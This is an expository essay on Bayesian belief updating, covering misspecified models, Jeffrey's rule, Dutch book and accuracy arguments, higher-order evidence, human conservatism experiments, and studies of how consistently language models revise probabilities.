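A general result describes where belief goes in such cases. Under fairly mild conditions, it concentrates on the hypothesis that is least bad at predicting the data, as measured by the logarithm of the likelihood. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, the average penalty per toss for a hypothesis θ is

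d(θ) = 0.6 × ln(0.6/θ) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/(1 − θ))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true bias of 0.6 is 0 for the truth and positive for every other hypothesis. It is 0.020 for a bias of 0.5 and 0.105 for a bias of 0.8. After n tosses, the odds against 0.8 relative to 0.5 grow by a factor of roughly e raised to the power of n times the difference between these divergences. For 100 tosses, that factor is e^8.45, or about 4,700.

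The least bad hypothesis can be one that looks further from the truth than another. If a coin lands heads 1% of the time and the only hypotheses are 0% and 50%, the first head rules out 0% and leaves 50% with a probability of 1. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, warn that the damage from a *misspecified model*, one that leaves out the process that produced the data, can range from none to severe. The damage depends on what the person wants to know. Because David believes the coin is fair, he would turn down an even-money bet on heads that he would win 60% of the time.

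Belief may not settle if two false hypotheses are equally far from the truth. This can happen if the coin is fair but the only biases considered are 0.4 and 0.6. The odds in favour of 0.6 are 1.5 raised to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 tosses, heads or tails will probably lead by at least 50, giving one of the false hypotheses odds of more than 600 million to 1. If the tosses continue, the lead will keep switching between heads and tails, and the person will be nearly certain of each hypothesis in turn.

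### Betting against someone who controls the coin

A long list of hypotheses does not help if they all share the same mistake, as the searchers for Air France 447 found with the beacons. Suppose Ana can bet on either side of each toss, winning $2 if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. She assumes the coin has a fixed bias, but her opponent secretly controls each toss and always makes it land against her.

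Ana bets on whichever side she thinks more likely, and on heads if they seem equally likely. She first bets on heads, and the coin lands tails. Her estimate of the bias falls to 1/3, so she bets on tails, and the coin lands heads. This returns her estimate to 1/2, and the pattern repeats. After 1,000 rounds she has seen 500 heads and 500 tails, and is more than 99% sure that the bias is between 0.45 and 0.55. She has lost $1,000, but she still expects to gain an average of 50 cents on the next bet, so her calculation gives her no reason to stop.

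Ana's losing streak does not alert her, because every exact sequence of tosses is equally unlikely with a fair coin. She compares only fixed biases, so the order of heads and tails gives her no information.

### Checking the model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi recommend testing the model itself, as a separate step from updating. They point out that the software calculates as if one of the listed hypotheses were certain to be exactly true, while the statistician who wrote the list knows that it is probably incomplete. The statistician should therefore use the fitted model to simulate new data sets and check whether the real data look like them.

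David can check his list by counting heads. His posterior is almost entirely on a fair coin, which would produce at least 60 heads in 100 tosses about 3% of the time, so that result is a little suspicious. A fair coin would produce at least 600 heads in 1,000 tosses less than once in a billion simulations. After a result like that, he should conclude that something is wrong with his list, even if he has no idea what to add.

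Counting heads would not help Ana, because 500 in 1,000 is what her model predicts. She would have to count something else, such as how often the coin switches sides. Her simulations would average about 500 switches, but the real data contain 999. Passing a check is therefore good evidence for a model only if a model that was wrong in a way that matters would probably have failed it.

Gelman and Shalizi illustrate the method with Gelman's research on income and voting in the United States. The first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs comparing the model's predictions with the survey answers showed that the model did not fit. A new model let the effect of income vary by state, and the researchers found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such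 as Connecticut. They had to expand the model again when they studied ethnic groups after the 2008 election. Bayesian methods made it possible to fit these models, but the researchers never calculated the probability that any of them was true.

Some Bayesians reply that the check could be built into a wider model. Mark Schervish argued in 1995 that anyone willing to consider a hypothesis outside the list should add it and calculate the posterior over the longer list. This would have worked for Ana. If she had given a one-in-a-million prior to the hypothesis that her opponent always made her lose, she would have thought it about 80% likely after just 20 rounds, when she had lost $20.

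Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can write down every hypothesis that might be true, and that a catch-all hypothesis would not solve this, for much the same reasons as with Mercury's orbit. They also prefer to expand a model when they can, but a check can show that a model is flawed before anyone has a better one. By 1900, for example, physicists had good reason to think that something in Newtonian physics had to change, though they did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics.

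Statisticians disagree about how often simulations like Gelman and Shalizi's detect a bad model, and with enough data almost any model in social science will fail some test. Gelman and Shalizi accept this. They already assume that the model is false, and say that the purpose is to learn how it fails. The statistician still has to judge which failures matter and what to try next. Schervish's longer list also requires judgement, since someone has to think of the dishonest opponent and choose a prior for them before the betting starts.

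## A cloth seen by candlelight: uncertain evidence and the reasons for updating

Conditionalization applies when a person becomes certain of the evidence, as Ana does when she sees the coin land heads. But people often learn something without becoming certain of anything. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the example of a cloth that looks green by candlelight but could be blue or even violet. He proposed a more general rule that covers such situations and includes conditionalization as a special case. Philosophers have defended both rules with arguments about betting and accuracy.

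### Jeffrey's rule

Suppose Elena, a cloth merchant, glimpses one of her cloths by candlelight and wonders whether it will sell tomorrow. She thinks violet cloth sells best.

| Colour | Credence before the glimpse | Credence after the glimpse | Credence in a sale if the cloth is this colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

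No colour has reached a credence of 1, so Elena cannot conditionalize on the colour. Jeffrey's rule instead takes an average over the colours, weighted by her new credences. If P stands for her credences before the glimpse and Q for those after it, then for any claim H

Q(H) = P(H | green) × Q(green) + P(H | blue) × Q(blue) + P(H | violet) × Q(violet)

Before the glimpse, her credence in a sale was 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.42. If her credence in one colour had risen to 1, the other terms would be zero and the rule would give the same answer as conditionalization.

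The rule follows from the laws of probability if Elena's credence in H given each colour stays the same, a condition called *rigidity*. This is plausible if she learned only about the colour from the glimpse. If she also noticed a moth hole, a sale would become less likely whatever the colour, and the rule would give too high a figure.

Conditionalization depends on rigidity too. Jeffrey's *Changing your Mind; Conditioning* illustrates this with a bag of jelly beans in which half the green ones are lime and half are mint. You draw one and see for certain that it is green. If mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that exact shade, you should be 2/3 confident that it is mint. Conditionalizing on "green" gives 1/2 because it leaves out the shade, which you also learned. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) calls it a judgement of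 irrelevance when one decides to disregard everything else one has learned.

### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey argues in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that people usually cannot state what they would have to conditionalize on. This is a reply to the possible objection that Elena became certain of how the cloth looked and should conditionalize on that. He borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you have no idea which. As soon as you hear the voice, you are about 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite about the sound justified the change, but you could not describe it, and would not recognize a correct written description. People recognize friends' faces, handwriting and familiar foods in the same way, and Jeffrey sees nothing irrational in it.

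The philosopher C. I. Lewis held that "if anything is to be probable then something must be certain". Jeffrey denied this and called his position *radical probabilism*. On this view, learning can change a person's credences without making the person certain of anything. As *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* explains, Jeffrey also denied that there is an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world. His view avoids the conflict between conditionalization and Cromwell's rule, since no observation has to receive a credence of 1.

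A drawback of Jeffrey's rule is that Elena cannot use it to check whether 0.70 was a reasonable response to the glimpse. Conditionalization also takes its evidence as given, but other people can usually check whether a test was positive or a coin landed heads. If Elena cannot say what made her 70% sure that the cloth was green, other people will find it much harder to assess whether she should have been.

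### What it means to be 80% sure of the evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a different way to handle uncertain evidence. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) compares his method with Jeffrey's rule, using a disease that 1% of people have and a test that is positive for 90% of ill people and 5% of healthy people. Someone reads a test result in the dark and is 80% sure it is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease, and Pearl's method gives 3%.

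The 80% means different things in the two methods. In Jeffrey's rule, it is the person's credence, after looking and all things considered, that the result is positive. A definite positive would make the disease 15.4% probable and a definite negative 0.1%, so the probability of disease is the weighted average, 0.8 × 15.4% + 0.2 × 0.1% ≈ 12%. In Pearl's method, the 80% describes only the strength of the new evidence, meaning that what the person saw is four times as probable if the result is positive as if it is negative.

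Only about 6% of all results are positive, so a glimpse with a likelihood ratio of 4 should leave the person 20% sure that this one is positive. Entering 20% in Jeffrey's rule gives Pearl's answer of 3%. The two methods therefore agree once it is clear what the number means, and *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) treats them within a single analysis. But someone who mistakes the strength of the evidence for a final credence will overestimate the risk of disease by a factor of four.

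The same distinction helps with a common objection to Jeffrey's rule, that its results depend on the order of experiences. Suppose a glimpse in a different light would have raised Elena's credence in violet from 40% to 60%. If she has this glimpse after the candlelit one and sets violet to 60%, her credence in a sale ends at 0.64. If the candlelit glimpse comes second, she ends with a credence of 5% in violet and 0.42 in a sale.

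A defender can reply that 60% was the right response only for someone who started at 40%. Someone who already had good reason to think the cloth was not violet should end up below 60% after the same glimpse. If we instead record how much each glimpse multiplies the odds of violet, the order no longer matters. The candlelit glimpse multiplies them by about 0.08, and the other glimpse multiplies them by 2.25. Together they take the probability of violet from 40% to about 11%, and the probability of a sale to 44%. Jacobs suggests that dependence on order could be an advantage in a model of human thinking, because people are sensitive to the order of information.

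Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, describes a case in which Jeffrey's rule leads someone towards a false belief. Freya, a microbiologist, thinks a sample is equally likely to contain strain A or strain B. A characteristic is present in 75% of the parts of a strain A sample and in every part of a strain B sample. The sample is in fact strain B. Freya inspects 40 parts, and each time is 70% sure that she saw the characteristic. Under the rule, her credence in strain A rises to 60% after one inspection, 80% after five and 99% after 40. Even if she had started out 99% sure of strain B, she would be only 53% sure of it after two inspections.

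Trpin calls the observations "non-misleading" because the characteristic was always present and the observer always thought it more likely present than absent. But the first inspection lowered her confidence that it was present from 87.5% to 70%. It made her less confident of something true, and in that sense it did mislead her. In Pearl's method, 70% would instead mean that each inspection gave evidence 7/3 times as probable if the characteristic was present as if it was absent. After 40 such inspections, she would be 99.8% sure of strain B. Trpin is right that the rule can be dangerous, but the danger here comes from setting her credence to 70% after every inspection, whatever she expected to see.

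### Learning later that the light was misleading

The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg raises a more difficult objection. Suppose that after the glimpse Elena discovers that the candle was behind green glass. She should become less confident that the cloth is green. But before she looked, she considered green glass equally probable whatever colour the cloth was. If she applies Jeffrey's rule to the colours alone, rigidity keeps those conditional credences fixed, so the glass is still irrelevant to the colour after the glimpse. Discovering the glass would then not change her confidence that the cloth is green.

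*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* replies that Elena's list of possibilities is too coarse. The glimpse should change how the light bears on the colour, so rigidity fails if the list includes only colours. Suppose she starts with a 30% credence that the cloth is green and, independently, a 10% credence that the glass is green. Through green glass, any cloth looks green. In ordinary light, a green cloth looks green 90% of the time and other cloths 10% of the time. If she considers every combination of cloth and glass, seeing a cloth that looks green raises her credence in a green cloth to 67% and in green glass to 25%. If she then learns that the glass is green, her credence in a green cloth returns to 30%, as it should.

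*Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) offers another defence, that a person can apply the rule to particular beliefs without assuming that rigidity holds for all the others. Both replies make the rule less widely applicable than the candlelight example suggests. *Updating Probabilities* also finds that the rule is rarely appropriate in realistic situations if the list of possibilities leaves out how the evidence came about. Jeffrey pointed out that rigidity always holds if the list is detailed enough, because each item then settles every question. But a person using such a list would have to assign every new credence directly, which he described as starting over from scratch.

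### A bookmaker who knows your plan

Both rules require people to keep some of their old conditional credences. The best-known argument for doing so is a *Dutch book* argument, which the philosopher David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together guarantee a loss.

Suppose Elena has not yet glimpsed the cloth, so her credence in violet is 0.4 and her credence in a sale if it is violet is 0.8. Tomorrow, before the shop opens, she will see the cloth in daylight and learn for certain whether it is violet. If it is, her credence in a sale should become 0.8 under conditionalization, but she plans to adopt 0.6 instead. A bookmaker who knows this offers her three deals, each at a price she considers fair at the time.

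- Tonight she buys ticket 1 for $80. It pays $100 if the cloth is violet and sells, nothing if it is violet and does not sell, and refunds her $80 if it is not violet. Its expected value to her is 0.32 × $100 + 0.6 × $80 = $80.
- Tonight she also buys ticket 2 for $8. It pays $20 if the cloth is violet, so its expected value is 0.4 × $20 = $8.
- In the morning, if the cloth is violet, she sells ticket 1 back for $60, which is what it is worth to someone with a credence of 0.6 in a sale.

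| | Cloth is violet | Cloth is not violet |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | pays $80, then sells for $60: −$20 | $80 refunded: $0 |
| Ticket 2 | pays $8, receives $20: +$12 | pays $8: −$8 |
| Total | −$8 | −$8 |

Elena loses $8 whatever colour the cloth is and whether or not it sells. If she planned to adopt a credence above 0.8, the bookmaker could reverse the deals on ticket 1 and sell her a smaller ticket 2. With a planned credence of 0.9, she would sell ticket 1 for $80 tonight and buy it back for $90 if the cloth is violet. If she also paid $4 for a ticket that pays $10 if the cloth is violet, she would lose $4 either way. She avoids a sure loss only if she plans to adopt 0.8. Trpin cites corresponding proofs for Jeffrey's rule. Brad Armendt showed in 1980 that people who depart from the rule when rigidity holds are open to a sure loss, and Brian Skyrms showed in 1987 that people who follow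 it are not.

The argument assumes that Elena will trade at any price she considers fair and that she has a definite plan, which the bookmaker knows. It also assumes that she can list in advance everything she might learn, and that she will become certain of exactly one item on the list, which will be true. Awareness growth violates the assumption about the list, because nobody can plan a response to a theory they have not thought of.

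The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the objection that the risk of losing money is a practical reason to avoid certain credences, and doesn't show that anything is wrong with them as beliefs. Someone who hates gambling could refuse every bet and lose nothing. Defenders reply that the loss is only a symptom of an inconsistency. Tonight Elena thinks that ticket 1 will be worth $80 if the cloth turns out violet, yet she plans to value it at $60 in that case.

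The philosopher David Christensen objected in 1991 that a bookmaker could also profit from a married couple who disagree, by trading with each of them. That would not make either of them irrational, so it is not obvious why one person's credences on two different days have to match. This is a good objection to a rule against unplanned changes of mind. It does not affect the case against Elena, whose present credences conflict with her present plan. But if she had no plan and woke up with a credence of 0.6, the bookmaker would not have known the night before which side of the bets to take, and the argument would not apply.

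### Expecting to be accurate

Other arguments are based on how close credences are to the truth rather than on money. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace published one in 2006. It requires a penalty for inaccuracy, such as the square of the distance between a credence and the truth. For a credence c that the cloth will sell, the squared penalty is (1 − c)² if it sells and c² if it does not.

If the cloth is violet, Elena currently thinks a sale has a probability of 0.8. The penalty she should expect from planning to adopt c in that case is

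0.8 × (1 − c)² + 0.2 × c² = 0.16 + (c − 0.8)²

The expected penalty is lowest, at 0.16, when c is 0.8, the credence that conditionalization requires. Her plan to adopt 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.20. Greaves and Wallace prove in general that conditionalizing is the plan with the lowest expected inaccuracy, judged by a person's present credences.

The result depends on the choice of penalty. If the penalty were the distance from the truth rather than its square, Elena would expect to do best by jumping to a credence of 1 after learning that the cloth is violet. Her expected penalty would be 0.2, compared with 0.32 for a credence of 0.8. Greaves and Wallace exclude such penalties by requiring that anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability should expect their own credences to do better than any others. This requirement is natural, since a penalty that violated it would encourage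 people to abandon their credences without new evidence. But someone who doubts the requirement has less reason to accept the conclusion.

The argument also uses Elena's present credences to judge her plan, so it may not persuade someone who doubts those credences. R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew avoided this problem in 2020 by scoring the credences and the plan together. They proved that for anyone who plans to violate conditionalization, some other combination of credences and plan is more accurate whatever happens. If someone plans to conditionalize, no other combination has this advantage over theirs.

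Elena, for example, distinguishes three possibilities: violet and sold (credence 0.32), violet and unsold (0.08), and not violet (0.60). For each, we square the distance between her credence and the truth, then add the three results. We do this for her credences tonight and for those she plans to have in the morning, and add the two totals. She could instead have credences of 0.27, 0.145 and 0.585 tonight and conditionalize, which would give her a credence of about 0.65 in a sale if the cloth is violet.

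| What happens | Elena's total penalty | Penalty for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Violet and sold | 1.149 | 1.140 |
| Violet and unsold | 2.029 | 1.993 |
| Not violet | 0.269 | 0.266 |

The alternative does better in every row, though the differences are small. But the alternative also changes Elena's credences tonight, so the comparison shows only that her credences and plan do not fit together, not which of them she should change. Briggs and Pettigrew assume a similar kind of penalty to the one Greaves and Wallace assume. They also assume that one may add the inaccuracy of tonight's credences to that of tomorrow's.

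*An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (Leitgeb and Pettigrew, 2010) also derives conditionalization from a requirement to minimize inaccuracy. They find that this requirement supports Jeffrey's rule only if rigidity is also assumed, and otherwise leads to a different rule.

These arguments rule out certain combinations of present credences and plans, but they don't show that the resulting beliefs are true. Suppose violet cloth sells on only one day in ten. If Elena conditionalizes, her credence in a sale will be 0.8. If she follows her inconsistent plan, it will be 0.6, which is closer to the true frequency, but the bookmaker could still take her $8 if she follows that plan.

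### A pilot who may be short of oxygen

The accuracy arguments also score a plan as if the person will carry it out correctly. Horowitz (2022), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a pilot, Aisha, who wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps make one answer 99% probable, but has to work out which. She calculates that she has enough, which is what the evidence supports. She then notices that she is flying high enough to be at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Pilots doing such calculations at this altitude get them right only half the time.

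The information about her altitude is *higher-order evidence*, evidence about how well she is reasoning or how good her other evidence is. More ordinary examples include learning that you are tired or biased, or that an equally well-informed person disagrees with you about the same evidence. Philosophers dispute whether the altitude information should change Aisha's credence that she has enough fuel.

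Some think the risk of hypoxia should not change Aisha's confidence that she has enough fuel. Hypoxia does not affect the amount of fuel in the tank, and if the gauges make it 99% probable that there is enough, they do so whether or not she is impaired. Standard Bayesianism supports this view because it describes someone who is certain of every logical and mathematical truth, including what the gauge readings imply. Such a person could conditionalize on the danger of hypoxia and stay at 99%. But this seems reckless for a real pilot over the Pacific. Aisha would be very confident of a conclusion while also thinking it quite likely that her evidence does not support it, a combination philosophers call *epistemic akrasia*.

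Others think she should lower her credence to what she can expect her evidence to support, given how reliable pilots are at that altitude. There is a 50% chance that she calculated correctly, in which case the probability of enough fuel is 0.99, and a 50% chance that she did not, in which case it is 0.01:

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.50

If such pilots were right 80% of the time, the same calculation would give 79%. To estimate her reliability, she has to set aside the calculation she is worried about. Otherwise she could argue that her reasoning must be fine because the gauges show enough fuel and she concluded there was enough. It is less clear how much she should set aside, since hypoxia could also have affected how she read the altimeter or reasoned about the risk.

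A third group thinks that both answers are right by different standards. One version distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Suppose that before take-off Aisha considers a plan to be 99% confident of whatever her evidence supports. The expected squared penalty is about 0.01 if she carries out the plan correctly, but 0.49 if she will get the calculation wrong half the time. A plan to stay at 50% whenever she is at risk of hypoxia has a penalty of 0.25. Believing what the evidence supports is therefore the better plan to follow, but staying at 50% is the better plan to make for someone who may be unable to follow the first one.

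This explains why both answers are attractive, but Aisha still has to decide whether to fly on. Other philosophers focus on what higher-order evidence gives people reason to investigate. Whatever her credence should be now, Aisha has good reason to descend to where there is more oxygen and redo the calculation.

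## Bags of poker chips: whether people and language models update this way

The betting and accuracy arguments are about how people should revise their credences. Only experiments can show whether they do, and finding that they don't would not refute the rule, just as people's mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. In the 1960s the American psychologist Ward Edwards began comparing people's answers with those given by Bayes' theorem. He found that people usually revised their credences in the right direction but not far enough.

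### Eight red chips and four blue

In a typical experiment there are two bags of poker chips. One is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that the chips came from the mostly red bag?

Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips give odds of (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. People typically answer between 70% and 80%.

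The probability depends only on how many more red chips than blue are drawn. Four red chips in a row would also give 97%, as would 52 red and 48 blue, although that split looks like almost no evidence. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that people's confidence depends more on how one-sided the evidence is than on how much of it there is.

Edwards called the shortfall *conservatism*. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013), a reissue of a 1968 chapter, he estimates that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should. With the 12 chips, this would produce answers between 66% and 84%. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism did not depend on the prior, stayed constant as more data came in, and was weaker when each piece of data was less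 informative.

The doctors who put the chance of cancer at 90% after a positive mammogram made the opposite mistake, moving much too far because they neglected the base rate. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that even when people are only judging how strong the evidence is, they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. This pattern appeared in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. They propose that people have only an imprecise sense of how informative a signal is, so they treat weak and strong signals too much alike. This would explain Edwards's results but not the doctors' answers, because the doctors overreacted to a positive mammogram, which is fairly strong evidence.

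### Why people move too little

Edwards thought that people understand what each chip shows but are bad at combining several. They may instead undervalue every chip, which would fit the finding that conservatism stays constant as chips accumulate. People may also cling to their first estimate, or avoid answers near 0% and 100% because they rarely use such numbers. In 1987, Lola Lopes got answers closer to Bayes' theorem by having participants first decide which hypothesis a piece of evidence favoured and then estimate by how much. A 1994 review concluded that conservatism was fairly robust but that nobody had established its cause.

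Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, suggest that some of this conservatism may be rational, because participants may not believe that the draws are random. In many of the classic experiments they would have been right, since the experimenter could feel which chips were which colour and choose the one the plan called for. Psychologists have often deceived participants in other experiments too, and one group of researchers suggested that the only irrational response might be to "fully believe anything the experimenter tells you".

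Suppose a participant distrusts the experimenter and thinks that half of the chips were chosen deliberately, with a deliberately chosen chip equally likely to be red or blue whichever bag is in use. The chance of seeing a red chip is then 60% with the mostly red bag and 40% with the other, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 2.33. The 12 chips then give a probability of 84% that the bag is the mostly red one. To reach 75%, in the middle of the typical range, the participant would have to think that about two-thirds of the chips were chosen deliberately.

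That is a lot of suspicion, so distrust probably explains only part of the effect. Distrust fits the finding that conservatism is weaker when each chip is less informative. A participant who thinks half of the chips are staged should give a chip from an 85% red bag about 42% of its proper weight, on a logarithmic scale, and a chip from a 55% red bag about 50%. But this kind of distrust can only weaken evidence, so it cannot explain why people overreact to weak signals.

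Corner and colleagues also assume that participants doubt each draw separately, but they acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, since one experimenter makes all the draws. A participant might instead suspect that the whole session was staged. That suspicion would limit the strength of the evidence however many chips were drawn, just as the chance of a laboratory error limits the strength of a DNA match.

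### The car that will not start

In the chip experiments, participants know there are only two bags. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested what people do when a list leaves some possibilities out. They asked volunteers to estimate how often various faults are responsible when a car won't start. One group saw a diagram, called a fault tree, with six named causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Another group saw the same diagram without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, so failures with those causes now belonged under "all other problems".

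| Cause | Full list | Short list, if people had adjusted fully | Short list, actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 19% | 31% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system, ignition system, vandalism | 39% | not listed | not listed |
| All other problems | 8% | 47% | 14% |

The answers in the last column are close to those of someone who treated the missing causes as impossible. Removing the 39% for those causes and scaling up the rest gives 43%, 32%, 12% and 13%. A third group saw a list without the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. They should have given "all other problems" 61%, but gave it 23%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake, increasing "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

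"All other problems" is an everyday catch-all hypothesis. Le Verrier had no way to tell how much credence to give his own catch-all, but here the answers to the full list provide a comparison, which shows that people's probabilities depend on which causes they are shown. It doesn't show which list leads to more accurate answers, because naming more causes could also make people overestimate their probability.

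In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) designed an experiment to distinguish three explanations. People may simply not think of the missing causes. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a faulty spark plug as one of the "other engine problems". Or they may reasonably assume that whoever made the list included the common causes. If this last explanation is right, people make the error because they trust the experimenter, whereas in the chip experiments they may err because they distrust the experimenter. According to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but even they did not fully adjust for what was missing.

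Later experiments looked at alternatives that people produce for themselves. In 1994 Derek Koehler found that people were less confident in hypotheses they had come up with than other people were when given the same hypotheses to assess, probably because coming up with an answer brings rival answers to mind. When people judge several mutually exclusive possibilities one at a time, their probabilities often add up to more than 100%. In 2003 Michael Dougherty and Jennifer Hunter found that this excess was smaller for people with more working memory, who can compare each possibility with more alternatives at once.

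### Bayesian models of the mind

Many cognitive scientists nevertheless think Bayesian updating describes much of how people learn. They apply it mainly to abilities such as recognizing categories and working out causes, rather than to explicit estimates of probability. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) discusses several of their models.

Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum showed in 2007 how a learner could acquire priors from experience. Suppose you have opened 20 bags of marbles, each containing only one colour, though the colour varied from bag to bag. If you draw a red marble from a new bag, you should be fairly confident the rest are red. If the earlier bags had all been mixtures, you could infer much less from one red marble. Their model learns how much bags vary at the same time as it learns what each contains. This answers the complaint that Bayesian models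 always start from priors chosen for convenience, at least for priors a learner could have acquired from earlier examples.

Other models try to explain people's mistakes. Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater propose that the brain considers a few samples of what might be true instead of storing a table of probabilities. Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman describe a search in which each hypothesis leads to others near it, so the starting point affects what a person finds. On this view, people who saw the short list of car faults may have gone wrong because their search never reached the ignition system. But a model with enough freedom in how it samples and searches can fit many different mistakes, so fitting any one of them is weaker evidence for the model.

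The psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected in 2011 that such models leave too much unexplained. For example, a model might show how a child works out whether "dog" refers to dalmatians, all dogs or all animals. The modeller has supplied those three categories, and updating only chooses between them. Jones and Love wanted an account of where the categories come from.

Wu develops this objection. Conditionalization scales existing probabilities up or down, but it cannot add a possibility to the hypothesis space or give one a meaning. When Elena glimpses her cloth by candlelight, she can use Jeffrey's rule to revise her credence that it is violet, but the rule does not explain how she came to know what violet is. Wu's main example is causation. Someone who watches billiard balls collide can learn to predict that the second ball will move, but all they see is one motion followed by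 another. The philosopher David Hume asked where we get the idea that the first ball *makes* the second one move. He answered that repetition produces a felt expectation, and that the idea comes from this feeling.

The strongest counterexample that Wu considers is a model by Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Tenenbaum. It starts with a meaningless symbol and learns laws in which the symbol comes to stand for an intervention, an action that changes something from outside. Wu accepts that the model really learns what a concept does. But it begins with a language for writing laws, and can have built-in detectors for events such as one object setting another in motion. It does not explain where these came from, or why a cause seems to force its effect. A defender can reply that a concept is just the role it plays, so the feeling that causes force their effects needs a separate explanation or none.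 Wu replies that this is a theory of meaning, which conditionalization can neither supply nor confirm.

Wu's narrower claim, that conditionalization alone does not explain where hypotheses come from, is hard to dispute because it follows from the formula. Models that explain more add something to conditionalization, such as a way to search for hypotheses or construct new ones. The claim about felt necessity assumes that Hume's question is a good one, and many defenders of these models would disagree. Neither claim is an objection to the rule as a norm, since a juror can weigh the evidence for murder correctly without being able to say how they acquired the concept of murder.

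Wu also argues that a correct posterior does not show that a learner can use what it has learned. For example, two machines might have to work out whether a hidden switch reverses every input or leaves it alone. One example is enough to tell, and both machines correctly move from 50% to certainty. The first machine also copies the answer into the memory that controls its responses, so it gets every later input right. The second does not, so it is right only when its original setting happens to be correct, which is half the time. Asking the machines only for their probabilities would not reveal this difference.

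### Predicting which way a language model will move

Language models generate text by predicting what comes next. In controlled tasks, small models can learn to match the exact Bayesian answer very closely. It is less clear how well large general-purpose models do with ordinary questions.

Some models give inconsistent probabilities even before they see new evidence. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, and Qwen3.8-27B, a general model whose weights are public. They asked, for example, whether one sentence contradicts another and, separately, whether it does *not*. The two probabilities should add up to 1. On average, Jev's total was off by 0.06. Qwen's was off by 0.29 when the researchers read the probabilities from the first word of its answer, and by 0.12 when it stated them in writing. Based on the first-word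 probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its denial in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev's probabilities for three mutually exclusive answers added up to 1.14 on average, much like the human judgements that add up to more than 100%. The researchers had switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, so they did not test whether reasoning would remove the inconsistency.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied what happens when a model does reason. Their test uses the rule that a Bayesian's expected posterior equals the prior, from which they conclude that a starting belief should not predict which way the belief will move. A model works through a question step by step, and a second model, usually GPT-4o, reads each step and rates the belief it expresses from 0 to 1. The researchers then fit a line through the results from many questions:

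change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

M is the Martingale Score, which should be close to 0. If it is 0.1, a claim the model first rates 80% likely will, on average, gain six percentage points relative to one it first rates 20% likely. A positive score means reasoning tends to reinforce the model's first opinion.

The researchers tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The questions covered forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. Each model reasoned with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to stick to its first view. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for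 opinions. Telling models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecast instead, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

A positive score does not always mean faulty updating, because the rule concerns what a reasoner expects given its own beliefs. Suppose a model starts too cautiously, at 60% on claims of which 80% are true and at 40% on claims of which 20% are true. It then receives evidence for or against each claim, with a likelihood ratio of 4. Its average belief will rise from 60% to 67% in the first group and fall from 40% to 33% in the second, which gives a score of 0.7 even though it updates perfectly.

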